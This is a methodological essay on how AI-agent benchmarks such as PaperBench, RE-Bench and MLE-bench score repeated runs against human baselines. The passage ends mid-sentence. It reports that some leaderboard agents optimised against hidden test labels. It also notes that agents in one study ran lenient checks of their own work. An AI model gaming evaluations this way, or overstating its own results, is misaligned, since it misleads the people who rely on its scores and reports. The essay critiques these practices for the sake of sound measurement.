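RE-Bench, PaperBench and MLE-bench compare agents with people, but none of them counts attempts the same way for both. If one side is scored on its best attempt and the other on its average, part of the gap between them comes from the scoring method. MLAgentBench avoids this problem because it compares agents with a baseline program.

| | Human score | Agent score |
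|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Best of 3 people per paper, picked after one week | Average of 3 runs |
| RE-Bench | One person's run for budgets up to 8 hours, best of 2 or 4 people for longer ones | Best of all the short runs that fit in the budget |
| MLE-bench | The place on an old Kaggle leaderboard that wins a medal | Share of attempts that reach that place |
| AIDE, Weco's own tests | Kaggle leaderboard, and one operator using ChatGPT | Best program by validation score |

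### PaperBench's three people per paper

Starace and colleagues used CV screening and a technical test to recruit eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working on one. They chose four of PaperBench's 20 papers and collected three independent attempts at each, matching people to the papers they felt most confident about. There were 12 attempts in total, so some people worked on more than one paper. The participants worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

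PaperBench graded the human attempts after one week and let only the best one on each paper continue. On one of the four papers, that attempt ended at 24 hours, so the headline comparison covers the other three. On those, the human score was 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. The human score is a best-of-3, while o1's appears to be an average, since its error bars come from three repeats.

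This favours the humans. Under the normal model used earlier for agents' attempts, the best of three people would score 0.85σ more than a typical one, where σ is now the standard deviation between people. With a σ of 10 points, that is 8.5 points. The human lead is 14.8 points, so a typical participant would only have tied with o1 if σ were about 17.5 points. Scores of 10%, 25% and 45% on the same paper have about that standard deviation. Such a spread is wide but not absurd, and outsiders can't check it because PaperBench doesn't publish individual human scores.

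The team picked the leader after a week, which makes the advantage smaller because that person may not have been the one who would have scored highest after 48 hours. As with selection by validation, the gain shrinks to ρ × 0.85σ, where ρ is now the correlation between an attempt's score after a week and the score it would eventually reach. With a σ of 10 and a ρ of 0.6, the gain falls from 8.5 points to 5.1. Starace and colleagues found that human scores rose slowly in the first hours, perhaps because people were still trying to understand the paper, so an early ranking may partly favor whoever starts coding first. The 41.4% probably lies between a typical participant's score and a true best-of-3.

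Another way to even up the comparison is to score o1 by its best attempt too. PaperBench reports the individual 12-hour runs for all 20 papers, and taking the best of o1's three runs on each paper raises its average from 24.4% to 29.8%. The same step raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the basic scaffold from 19.8% to 25.3%. If o1 gained as much on the three papers that the humans worked on, it would score about 32% there, and the human lead would shrink from 15 points to about 9. That lead would rest on only three papers, and with a σ of 10, luck in who took part would typically move the human average by about 4 points.

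The 48 hours that Starace and colleagues counted for human participants include time when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended, for example overnight. o1's longest run was 36 hours. o1 was ahead of the humans at first, but its score mostly levelled off after an hour, and the humans passed it after 24 hours. More time would probably have helped o1 little, so the difference between 36 and 48 hours matters less than how attempts were counted.

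Even the best humans replicated few of the findings. On the three papers, they met 72.4% of the requirements for code, 20.4% for running experiments and 8.9% for matching results. In its 36-hour runs, o1 met 42.4%, 7.4% and 1.4%, but its figures cover all 20 papers, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

### RE-Bench's time budgets

The information about RE-Bench below is second-hand and comes from a later METR evaluation of a single model and from other groups' summaries of the original results.

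METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports 71 eight-hour runs by 61 people with professional machine learning experience. Most people attempted one task once, and each task had roughly ten runs. The participants included contacts of METR's staff, applicants for a research job there, and graduate students. METR matched them to tasks by expertise and allowed them to use AI assistants. It asked them to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight, and recorded both. The average after eight hours was 0.64 on RE-Bench's scale.

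No expert worked on a task for longer than eight hours. METR used the better of two different experts' eight-hour runs as the 16-hour human score, and the best of four as the 32-hour score.

METR filled the agent's time budget in a similar way, but with much shorter runs. It ran R1 in the AIDE scaffold for 30 minutes at a time, so the score for a one-hour budget is the best of two runs, for two hours the best of four, and so on. METR chose 30 minutes after a little experimentation and used other run lengths and scaffolds for other models.

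The table applies this schedule to each budget. The last two columns give the expected gain over a single run, in standard deviations, assuming scores are normally distributed. The standard deviation is between people for humans and between runs of the same agent for agents.

| Hours per task | Human score | Agent score | Human gain | Agent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One person, partway through a run | Best of 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
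| 8 | One person | Best of 16 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 16 | Best of 2 people | Best of 32 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 32 | Best of 4 people | Best of 64 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

At two and eight hours, the agent's score is the best of many runs, while the human score comes from a single attempt. Beyond eight hours, selection helps the humans more. Between 8 and 32 hours, selection among people alone raises the human score by one standard deviation, while the agent's score rises by about 0.6 standard deviations because the best of 16 runs is already hard to beat. People also probably differ from each other more than runs of one agent do.

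The published results show agents ahead of humans on short time budgets but behind on long ones. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, part of its annual AI Index, reports that the top AI systems scored four times as high as the experts with a two-hour budget, and that the experts outscored them two to one at 32 hours. Jiang and colleagues reprint METR's curve for AIDE with o1-preview, which was ahead of the humans within six hours until they caught up. They attribute this to AIDE always improving its current best program, which can leave it stuck on a mediocre approach. That may be right, but the way human scores were calculated also explains some of the pattern. The two-hour human score was taken partway through an eight-hour attempt, which the person had to plan for as a whole, and the 32-hour human score is the best of four attempts.

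It is hard to say whether best-of-4 understates or overstates what one expert would achieve in 32 hours. It could understate it because one person keeps everything learned on the first day, whereas four people each start from nothing. It could also overstate it if one of the four has a good idea that the others would never have had. METR acknowledges that the method may not represent how people perform with more time, and that aiming for good scores at both the two-hour and eight-hour marks may have lowered the experts' scores at each.

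AIDE's best-known win was on the task of speeding up a GPU program, where Jiang and colleagues report that it beat all nine human experts "within 64 hours". But METR's experts worked in eight-hour runs, so probably none of them spent 64 hours on the program. The figure is probably the total for eight runs, pooled like the 16-hour and 32-hour scores. If so, the agent beat the best of a group of experts who had eight hours each. That is still impressive, because beating all nine is much harder than beating their average.

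### Where best-of-k went wrong on RE-Bench

METR scored R1 on six of RE-Bench's seven tasks. It dropped the one in which the agent runs small experiments to work out how model performance scales and then has to commit to specific numbers, because it judged that taking the best of many runs gave agents an unfair advantage there. Models often did well on this task by luck. They would not have thought to try other numbers on their own, but their guesses varied across dozens of runs, and best-of-k kept the luckiest one.

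The number of runs behind the longer budgets is also unclear. METR ran R1 at least seven times on each task, but a 16-hour score needs 32 half-hour runs. Unless METR made far more runs than the minimum, it must have drawn the same runs repeatedly, which caps the score at the best run it has. With only seven runs, 32 draws would include the best one more than 99% of the time, so the score would effectively be a best-of-7. If scores are normally distributed, the expected score is then 1.4 standard deviations above average instead of 2.1, which would make R1 look weaker than it was.

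METR rated R1 level with an expert at the 28th percentile when it had 16 hours per task. Its 16-hour score was about the same as o1's one-hour score, so the extra tries did not make up for R1 being a weaker model.

METR also discarded all runs that ended in server errors, and warns that this may inflate agents' scores because careless agents can cause these errors.

METR's researchers later moved to a measure that uses repeated runs only to estimate a success rate, rather than taking the best of them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a mixture of tasks that includes RE-Bench, then found the length of task, in human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length, which they call the model's time horizon, was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

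When METR calculated R1's 35-minute time horizon, it timed only the successful human attempts but counted all of R1's failures against the model. A task that some experts failed can therefore look short, which probably makes agents' horizons look shorter than they should.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists pass-or-fail results on the seven tasks for 37 models, taken from METR's time-horizon logs. The values, apparently average success rates, are 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's 0.62 isn't comparable to the human experts' 0.64, because the human figure is an average of graded scores after eight hours.

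### Kaggle leaderboards as the human side

MLE-bench compares agents with the people who entered each Kaggle competition, using the competition's leaderboard, so it did not need to recruit anyone. The threshold for a bronze medal depends on the number of teams. With 300 teams, an agent must place in the top 100, which means beating two thirds of them, while in the largest competitions it must beat 90%. MLE-bench applies these rules even to competitions where Kaggle gave no medals.

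The human scores on those leaderboards already reflect a lot of selection. At five scored submissions a day, a team that worked for two months could use 300 scores to learn which ideas worked. Medals then go only to the best of these teams. An agent has at most 24 hours and never sees a leaderboard score, so even eight attempts at a medal look modest compared with the number of scored submissions available to the winning teams.

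Other differences help the agents. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can use newer methods and tools than the original competitors had, and that their models may have been trained on text about the competitions. To check whether such training affected the results, they measured how familiar GPT-4o's underlying model was with each competition's page and most popular discussion posts, and found no link between familiarity and performance. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. These results are fairly reassuring for GPT-4o, although Chan and colleagues caution that subtler effects are possible and that later models could differ.

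The test data differ as well. Kaggle often never released its hidden labels, so MLE-bench uses new test sets split from the public training data, usually 10% of it. In a competition on predicting the decline of patients with a lung disease, Kaggle tested entries on about 170 patients, while MLE-bench uses about 18 of the 176 in the training data. In another, on finding structures in kidney images, MLE-bench's test set has three images. A small test set may happen to be easier or harder than Kaggle's, which shifts every attempt's score in the same direction, so rerunning the agent doesn't remove the error. A small test set also makes each score depend more on luck, and pass@k counts a success even if only one of the k attempts succeeds by luck. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions and gold-medal submissions got results consistent with the human leaderboard, and they expect scores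 to be comparable on average.

The paper also compares o1-preview with Kaggle Grandmasters, the site's top rank. Becoming a Grandmaster takes five gold medals, and o1-preview averaged seven per pass through the 75 competitions. Chan and colleagues caution that the competition data was modified and that newer technology is now available. A person can also collect five golds over any number of entries and years, while o1-preview had one attempt at each competition. However, only nine people have ever won medals in 75 or more different competitions, so the maximum score on MLE-bench is far beyond what almost any human has achieved.

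A leaderboard comparison depends heavily on which competitions are chosen. In Weco's own tests, Jiang and colleagues found that AIDE beat the median competitor in half of 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data. Chan and colleagues estimate that the best models available when Weco announced AIDE would have beaten the median competitor in only about 10% of MLE-bench's competitions, and conclude that these are harder.

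Weco also had a person attempt the 16 competitions with ChatGPT's help, prompting it repeatedly and submitting the first valid result. AIDE's 10-point lead is therefore the gap between the best result of a whole search and a person's first working answer. A person who had used the same hours to keep improving might have closed that gap.

### How many tries an agent should get

One argument for giving agents many attempts is that their runs can be cheap. On Weco's Kaggle tasks, Jiang and colleagues paid at most about $2.50 per task for the language model. PaperBench runs are far more expensive, but the argument still applies to some extent. At $100 an hour, the rate Starace and colleagues assume for a human grader, 48 hours of a participant's time would cost $4,800, the same as twelve 12-hour runs of o1 at $400 each. Judging by o1's gain from best-of-3, its scores on a single paper vary between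 runs with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 12 runs would average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. That would raise o1's score from 26.6% to about 37%, closing most of the gap with the humans' 41.4% for the same money.

However, the user would have to know which of the 12 runs was best. On PaperBench, only grading with the hidden rubric would show that, and each rubric took several weeks to write. This problem doesn't arise on most RE-Bench tasks because the agent can run the scoring function itself.

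Agents can also work in parallel. An agent running on 64 machines can use up a 32-hour budget in half an hour, which a single human expert can't do. RE-Bench's budgets don't reflect this speedup because they add up the hours of all the runs.

Human experts usually get one attempt, so an expert who does poorly on RE-Bench gets a poor score, while an agent can try again after a poor half-hour run. It seems unfair to compare a person's only result with an agent's best of 16.

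An expert's single run also contains many tries. Over eight hours, a person can test an idea, check the score and try something else, while remembering what went wrong. Independent runs are a crude substitute for this, though they may be the best one available for a model like R1. METR found that R1 could not debug its own code over repeated attempts and would probably have done better by starting again. An expert's failed ideas count against the eight hours, so an agent's restarts should count against its time too. RE-Bench does this by comparing agents and experts at equal total hours, which makes its comparison fairer than PaperBench's.

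The objection about luck is harder to answer. On the task that METR dropped, the gain came from the evaluator launching many runs and keeping the best guess, and the model contributed little. A program that relaunches the model can arguably count as part of the scaffold when the score measures something that lasts, such as a GPU program that runs faster. AIDE does much the same within a single run. But the argument fails when an attempt can score well by guessing, because someone who later needs to answer a similar question can't tell a lucky guess from a good one. METR was sensible to drop the task, and doing so made the agents' scores more conservative.

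The right number of tries also depends on what the comparison is for. A company deciding whether to buy computing time or hire another engineer should compare the best result each can deliver for the same money, including the cost of identifying that result. Judging whether an agent could do a researcher's job without anyone checking its work requires the average score of single runs and the score of a typical person. PaperBench reports the average for agents but not a typical person's score, because its only human score is the best of three attempts.

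## How system cards and the MLE-bench leaderboard reported repeated runs

MLE-bench and PaperBench scores appear in system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. MLE-bench also has a public leaderboard where outside teams post their scores. OpenAI's card for its o1 models gave a score for the best of ten attempts, while the leaderboard asks for an average over at least three runs, so an agent that scores 37% in the card is very different from one that scores 37% on the leaderboard.

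### The o1 system card

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, December 2024) presents MLE-bench as a measure of progress towards AI that improves itself. It defines the score as "bronze pass@1 or pass@n", the share of competitions in which a model can earn at least a bronze medal, where n is the number of attempts.

The strongest result in the card is OpenAI's pass@10 score for o1-preview, which earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of competitions when given ten attempts at each. This fits the MLE-bench paper, where o1-preview reached 34.1% with eight attempts. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, so two more could have added at most about five points. At 24 hours per attempt, ten attempts take up to 240 hours per competition. If OpenAI followed the paper's rule of reporting pass@k only for k up to half the number of runs, it needed 20 passes through the benchmark, or 36,000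 GPU-hours per model.

The choice of k changed how the models compared. OpenAI reports that o1-preview and o1 performed similarly with few attempts, but that with ten attempts o1-preview was ahead of o1 by 13%, or by 10% when o1 was tested before its safety mitigations. If these are percentage points, o1 scored 24% with the mitigations and 27% before them.

The simple model used earlier for MLE-bench, in which an agent has the same chance of a medal in some competitions and no chance in the rest, shows how this could happen. If both models won medals in 17% of single attempts, o1 would win about 70% of the time in about 18 competitions, and o1-preview a little under half the time in about 28. o1 would then be more reliable, while o1-preview would be able to win medals in more competitions. A card that reported only pass@1 would have shown a tie, and one that reported only pass@10 would have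 shown the older o1-preview clearly ahead.

OpenAI gave a good argument against best-of-k scores elsewhere in the same card. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, it gave each model five tries per problem and used pass@1 as its primary metric, explaining that a real software engineer has to write a fix without knowing the correct tests in advance. The same reasoning applies to MLE-bench, though a best-of-10 score can still be useful in a safety report as a rough upper limit on what the model could do.

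The pass@1 score for SWE-bench Verified was also slightly generous. OpenAI averaged only over the tries that produced a valid, non-empty patch, and counted a problem as failed if all five tries were invalid. If two of the five tries produce valid patches and one of those is correct, the problem scores 50% under this rule, but 20% if every try counts. MLE-bench counts an attempt without a valid submission as a failure, so the card's two pass@1 scores are calculated differently when runs are invalid.

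Another chart in the card shows success rates at general agentic tasks. For each model, OpenAI plotted the higher of the pass rates from before and after the safety mitigations, "for ease of visualization". If the two versions were equally good, this would overstate the rate by about 0.56 standard errors on average, the same gain as from taking the best of two attempts. That bias is small, and overstating a model's abilities is the more cautious error in a document about risk.

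### Comparing one card with another

The model name in an OpenAI system card does not always identify which version OpenAI tested. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that much of the testing in the card was not done on the version of o1 that OpenAI released.

The comparison models can change as well. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports figures for the latest versions of models already in service, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini. This makes sense within one card, since it compares the new model with what people are currently using. But GPT-4o's scores in two different cards may come from different versions of the model, so any difference between them could reflect the version change as well as ordinary variation between runs. The policy that the scores inform has changed too. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* was the first under version 2 of the Preparedness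 Framework, which OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards.

Later cards also use fewer tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI lists "MLE-bench-30 (n=30)" and "Paperbench-10 (n=10)" among its tests of AI self-improvement. The full benchmarks have 75 competitions and 20 papers, respectively. In the GPT-5.2-Codex list, n seems to be the number of tasks, whereas in the o1 card it was the number of attempts.

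A score on 30 competitions is comparable with one on 75 only if the two sets are equally hard. For example, o1-preview scored twice as high on the 22 easiest competitions as on all 75. A score on 30 is also less certain, since each competition counts for 3.3 percentage points instead of 1.3 and the task-sampling error is about 1.6 times as large. For PaperBench, going from 20 papers to 10 makes the error 1.4 times as large.

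### What the leaderboard asks for

The MLE-bench leaderboard has stricter rules than the system cards. Chan and colleagues recommend at least three runs per competition and ask teams to report the average medal rate with one standard error, as well as separate scores for the easy, medium and hard competitions. Teams may change the paper's time limit and hardware if they report the changes, but the leaderboard has a column for running time and not for hardware.

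The leaderboard counts any competition missing from a team's run as a failure. Footnotes mark four teams' scores as including such failures. This rule can only lower an average, so it removes any incentive to leave out bad runs.

The leaderboard also requires a grading report for each run, and all 26 entries listed in mid-February 2026 had them. These reports matter more than the summary scores because readers can use them to calculate pass@3 for any entrant or compare two agents competition by competition.

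The ± on the leaderboard has changed meaning. In an older version, Chan and colleagues listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE at 19.4 ± 4.9% on the 22 easiest competitions. The later version lists 19.70 ± 1.52%. Both scores fit about 13 medals in 66 attempts. The older error is calculated as if the 66 attempts were independent, as in the MLE-bench paper. The newer one is the standard error across the three runs, which must have earned five, four and four medals. The same change reduced the error for GPT-4o with OpenHands from 1.3 points to 0.44, while its average moved only from 5.1% to 4.89%.

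The new error is a cleaner measure of seed error, but it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of competitions and can be very small by luck when there are only three runs. The smallest possible non-zero error for three runs over 75 competitions is 0.44 points, which occurs when one run wins one medal more or fewer than the other two. Four of the 26 entries have this error.

In mid-February 2026, Disarray led the MLE-bench leaderboard with 77.78 ± 0.44%, using a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The next four systems were within about three points of each other, with LoongFlow at 62.66%, MLEvolve and PiEvolve at 61.33% each, and Famou-Agent 2.0 at 59.56%.

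MLEvolve and PiEvolve tied, but MLEvolve took 12 hours per run and PiEvolve took 24. PiEvolve's 12-hour entry scored 52.0%, more than nine points below MLEvolve. Both systems used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as their main model, though the two teams may have used different hardware.

### Test scores in the entrants' hands

Entrants run MLE-bench on their own machines. The software builds each test set from public data and includes a command that grades any submission, so a team has the answers while its agent is working. Each team has to keep the grader hidden from its own agent.

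This led to a dispute over LoongFlow, which hundredwz submitted on behalf of its developers. A commenter, AtrixTang, objected that the agent optimised directly on feedback from the private test set, because each round of its search compared the submission file with the true answers. LoongFlow's three runs and their average comply with the leaderboard's rules on repeats. But if the objection is right, every run used the true answers to choose among its candidates, and the average is a single-attempt score for an agent with access to answers that no user would have.

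Test-score feedback could easily affect the ranking. In Toledo and colleagues' experiments, it raised scores by up to 16.6 points on the 22 easiest competitions. LoongFlow led the next entry by 1.3 points. Test feedback alone could explain Disarray's 10.6-point lead over MLEvolve on the 22 easiest competitions. Disarray's lead on the 15 hardest was 29 points, and nobody has measured how much test feedback raises scores there.

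The leaderboard marks LoongFlow and Disarray in a column called "Known Leakage". Chan and colleagues fill in this column when a team reports that its own agent uses leaked test labels, so an empty cell only means that the team reported nothing. 12 of the 26 entries have no public source code to check. According to Orze, a later entrant, Disarray was disqualified for test-set feedback and is listed in a separate table.

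Entrants have since begun to address the question when they submit. Orze says it chose its submissions only by internal cross-validation and used no test-set signals during the runs. Dalpha, which entered Cobra Agent, responded to the concerns about label leakage in its submission and listed its hardware, time limit and three separate runs. One of its machines had a GPU with 80 GB of memory, while the recommended GPU has 24 GB.

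Orze's score also shows why the number of runs matters. Orze and Disarray both scored 90.91% on the 22 easiest competitions, winning medals in 20. Disarray's score is the average of three runs that each won 20 medals, but Orze submitted only one run. A standard error can't be calculated from the total of a single run, though the formula from the MLE-bench paper would give 6.1 points.

Chan and colleagues list known problems in 11 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions. In four of these, the files given to the agent contain information about the test labels. In one of the four, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, and a field naming the giver reveals the answer. In three others, the top human score is so close to the median that a tiny improvement can decide a medal.

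Chan and colleagues are postponing the fixes to a second version of the benchmark so that existing scores remain valid. Until then, they ask teams to keep including the flawed competitions. The four competitions with leaked labels are worth 5.3 points of the total score, more than the gap between second and fifth place. An agent that finds the leaks will find them in most of its runs, so averaging over seeds doesn't remove their effect.

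### What two entrants disclosed

The papers behind leaderboard entries vary in how they report runs, even within a single paper. *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that searches over programs as AIDE does but can also combine ideas from different branches of the search. With DeepSeek R1 and 12 hours per run, the agent, listed on the leaderboard as InternAgent, won medals in 36.4 ± 1.2% of attempts, averaged over three seeds. The paper gives the hardware, the step limit and the search settings.

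AutoMLGen guides its search with the score that each candidate program prints. Near the end, it combines the best candidates into one solution, so it relies less on a single lucky validation score than AIDE does.

It leads Neo, the next agent in the paper, by 2.2 points, or about one and a half standard errors. Its shorter time budget is a stronger argument in its favor, since Neo took 36 hours per run.

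Du and colleagues copied their rivals' scores from the leaderboard and other papers, and the errors reported with these scores are of different kinds. For o1-preview with AIDE, the table lists the older error of 1.1 points, while AutoMLGen's error of 1.2 points is a standard error across three runs. AIDE with DeepSeek R1 is listed at 14.7 ± 0.0%, with an asterisk marking it as a single run, so the zero is a placeholder. The MLE-bench formula gives an error of 4.1 points for that run's 11 medals in 75 attempts.

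The team tested the parts of its agent with one run each on the 22 easiest competitions:

| Version of the agent | Medals (of 22) | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tree search | 9 | 40.9% |
| With a library of expert advice | 11 | 50.0% |
| With advice and memory within a branch | 13 | 59.1% |
| Full system | 15 | 68.2% |

Each step adds exactly two medals, or 9 points, which could easily be luck, though the total gain of 27 points probably isn't. The full system's three main runs on the same competitions averaged 62.1 ± 3.0%, which fits 15, 13 and 13 medals. The standard deviation is therefore about 5 points across runs of the same agent, and about 7 points for the difference between two single runs.

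The full system's 15 medals also equal the best of its three main runs, which could be a coincidence. If the bottom row reports that best run, then it is a best-of-3 score and the other rows are single attempts.

*The FM Agent* describes the Baidu system behind the Famou-Agent entries on the leaderboard. It reports 43.56 ± 1.78% and calls the ± one standard error over three runs. The leaderboard has the same average with an error of 0.89. Both errors are consistent with runs that won 34, 32 and 32 medals, for which the standard error is 0.89 percentage points and the run furthest from the average is 1.78 points away. The paper's errors for other agents' valid submissions and gold medals fit the same pattern when compared with the standard errors in Du and colleagues' table, so the mistake was probably systematic.

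The mistake makes FM Agent's result look less certain than it was. The paper's abstract claims a gain of 4.0 points over the previous best, an agent called Operand ensemble. That gain is about four standard errors using the leaderboard's error values, but only about one using the paper's, which include an unexplained 3.26 for Operand ensemble.

The paper's section on MLE-bench gives the number of runs and the model, but not the time limit, the hardware or the data on which the system scored its candidates. The scoring data matters most for an agent built around large-scale search, because it determines whether the search optimised validation or test scores.

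### Benchmarks from late 2026

Newer research benchmarks usually report an average over a few runs, but they use repeats differently. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built *ARE-bench* from 75 requests in real research projects, such as repairing a failed training run, and gave agents the project's files as they were at the time of the request. Each task has a checklist of about 16 items, and an attempt succeeds only if every item passes. They ran each of seven models three times per task and describe the result as single-attempt pass@1.

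GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 66.2 ± 5.4% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9 ± 4.3%. The paper states that the ± figures are standard deviations of the three rounds. Dividing them by the square root of three gives standard errors of 3.1 and 2.5 points, which can be compared with the leaderboard's errors. A t-test on the three rounds gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the gap between the two models, so three rounds are not quite enough to establish the ranking, though comparing the models task by task might be.

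The all-or-nothing rule gives much lower scores than partial credit would. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 92.7% of the items in a task's checklist, and 47 of its 76 failed attempts missed only one or two. Lin and colleagues also cite Qwen3.8-Max's score of 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper variant that doesn't run the code, as an example of a near-perfect result that leaves much of research untested.

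*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the grading but not the attempts. It asked nine agents to write one follow-up to each of 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists who worked on the originals had proposed but not yet published. GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times, and a requirement counted as met only if it passed at least three times.

When an agent stopped, the team restarted it in the same workspace, for up to five rounds, unless the agent judged its work complete. These rounds are part of one attempt because each builds on the files from the previous one. The agents were poor judges of when they were done, and 58 of the 64 runs the team read included lenient checks of the agent's own work.

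None of the 135 submissions met all the requirements. An agent that failed on all 15 papers could still have a true success rate of up to 18%, but all nine agents failed on every paper, so repeat runs would be unlikely to change the overall result.

The grading rule may have contributed a little. If the judge has a 90% chance of passing a requirement that a submission meets, that requirement would get at least three of four votes about 95% of the time, and a submission that met 30 out of 30 requirements would pass only about 20% of the time. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is doubtful for four verdicts from one model. The best agent met only 84% of the requirements specific to each direction, so most submissions would have failed under a more lenient rule too.

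Differences between agents are harder to establish from one run. GPT-6 Astra passed the checks for honest reporting on 11 of 15 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, but the 95% intervals, about 45% to 92% and 16% to 68%, overlap. The time required probably explains the choice to use a single run. The submissions took 1,943 hours to produce, about 14 hours each, and two more runs of everything would have added nearly 3,900 hours.

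The table compares how the documents report their runs. A dash means a missing figure.

| Document | Date | Runs per task | Statistic | Who or what selects | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 card, MLE-bench | December 2024 | – | Pass@1 and pass@10 | Hidden grader, for pass@10 | – |
| OpenAI, o1 card, SWE-bench Verified | December 2024 | 5 | Average of valid tries | No selection between tries | – |
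| Chan and colleagues, leaderboard | February 2026 | At least 3 | Average medal rate | The agent, with test feedback marked if the team reports it | One standard error across runs |
| Du and colleagues, main results | 2025 | 3 | Average medal rate | Candidates' own scores, then a combination of the best | One standard error across runs |
| Du and colleagues, tests of parts | 2025 | 1 | Medal rate of one run | Same as above | None |
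| *The FM Agent* | 2025 | 3 | Average medal rate | An evaluator's score | Largest deviation from the average, labelled as a standard error |
| Lee and colleagues | October 2026 | 1, graded four times | Share of submissions that meet every requirement | The agent decides when it is finished | None in the main results |
| Lin and colleagues | November 2026 | 3 | Average success rate | No selection between runs | Standard deviation of the three rounds |

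## How the headline numbers were misread

A benchmark score holds only for the conditions in which it was measured, and people tend to leave those conditions out when they repeat the number. Readers can mistake the result of k attempts for the result of one, credit the agent with a choice that was made using the hidden grader's scores, or generalize from a handful of tasks to a whole profession. Some of these misreadings start in the papers' own abstracts.

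### 16.9% and 34.1% on MLE-bench

MLE-bench gives two scores for o1-preview with AIDE. The abstract says the agent earns at least a bronze medal "in 16.9% of competitions" and doesn't mention how many attempts it had. The introduction gives 34.1% "using pass@8". The paper labels the higher score wherever it appears, so anyone who repeats 34.1% without the label has left it out themselves.

The lower number is easier to misread in the original paper. Chan and colleagues conclude that o1-preview with AIDE "can achieve a medal in 16.9% of competitions". If "can" means that the agent succeeds at least some of the time, 16.9% is too low. Its pass@8 score was 34.1%, and pass@k never falls as k grows, so over 16 attempts it must have won a medal at least once in 26 or more of the 75 competitions. The introduction is clearer because it adds "on average" after the 16.9%.

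The introduction also makes it easy to think that the agent picked its own winning attempts. Chan and colleagues present the 34.1% as an example of performance improving with more attempts, then use "Similarly" to introduce GPT-4o's rise from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24. AIDE did choose its own final answer in the 100-hour run, but the 34.1% depends on the hidden grader picking the winning attempt.

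Chan and colleagues also compared one model's pass@k with another's pass@1 in the caption of their plot of repeated attempts. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with six attempts and o1-preview scored 16.9% with one. The caption gives both values of k, so the comparison is accurate, but shortening it to "GPT-4o matches o1-preview" would make it false.

In the AIDE paper, Jiang and colleagues correctly report the 16.9% as the result of a single pass. They then make a mistaken comparison, writing that o1-preview with AIDE won nearly four times as many medals as OpenHands, which Chan and colleagues ran only with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o in both scaffolds, AIDE won about twice as many medals (8.7% against 4.4%), and the other factor of two comes from switching AIDE to a better model. Jiang and colleagues give the twofold figure in their introduction, but add that the gap widens with o1-preview. MLE-bench's results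 can't show this because they don't include OpenHands with o1-preview.

Some later papers also use "any medal" differently from MLE-bench, where it means a medal in a single attempt. In the per-competition results in *ScienceFlow*, the "Any-Medal" checkmark means a medal in at least one of three runs, but the score next to it is the average of all three. *Praxist* (2026), which presents another agent for machine learning tasks, calculates the any-medal rate from one recorded score per competition. Praxist won medals in 60 of the 75 competitions (80.0%), and Anthropic's Claude Code won medals in 55 (73.3%).

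That 80.0% is higher than any entry on the public leaderboard in mid-February 2026, but the developers kept their results separate because leaderboard entries follow different rules for runs and average over several seeds. They compare Praxist only with agents they ran themselves on the same hardware. The comparison with Claude Code still differs in both agent and model, since Praxist used a DeepSeek model and Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.8.

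### AIDE and the 51% of humans

Weco AI announced AIDE in April 2024, claiming that it beat more than half of human competitors on Kaggle. The AIDE paper gives the figure behind this claim, an average of 51.38% on a measure called "Exceeds % of humans". For each competition, Jiang and colleagues calculated the share of teams ranked below AIDE on the leaderboard, then averaged the shares.

The average covers 16 competitions with tabular data. Weco chose them from its own set of 63 because they were relatively simple and ran mostly without a GPU. Eleven have "playground" in their names, Kaggle's label for practice contests. On all 63 competitions, which include image and time series problems, AIDE beat 48.23% of competitors on average and the median competitor in 49.21% of competitions. AIDE therefore beats more than half of humans on the smaller set but less than half on the full one. The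 difference is well within the error on the smaller set, for which the paper gives no error bars.

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the 16 competitions that AIDE is "consistently delivering competitive results against a diverse set of real-world machine learning challenges". Their own figures don't support "consistently" very well, since AIDE came 262nd of 3,243 teams in a bike rental demand contest but 1,126th of 1,294 in one of the playground contests. Beating half the humans here means beating half the teams on a Kaggle leaderboard. Anyone can enter, and some entrants may have submitted once and moved on.

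The "Above Median" column in the per-competition results is also wrong, with all 16 entries reversed. It has "False" for the bike competition, where AIDE beat 92% of teams, and "True" for the playground competition, where it beat 13%. Perhaps the code checked whether AIDE's rank was a larger number than the median rank, which would mean a worse place. The share in the summary is still correct at 50%, because AIDE was above the median in eight competitions and below it in the other eight.

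The 50% figure is imprecise. Eight wins in 16 contests are compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 75%. Three of the eight wins were within 2.3 percentage points of the median, and in a contest on film revenues AIDE came 692nd out of 1,395, six places above the middle team.

Chan and colleagues answered Weco's claim with their estimate that models of that time would beat the median in only about 10% of MLE-bench's competitions, which they consider harder. The gap is too big to be luck, but it has other causes too:

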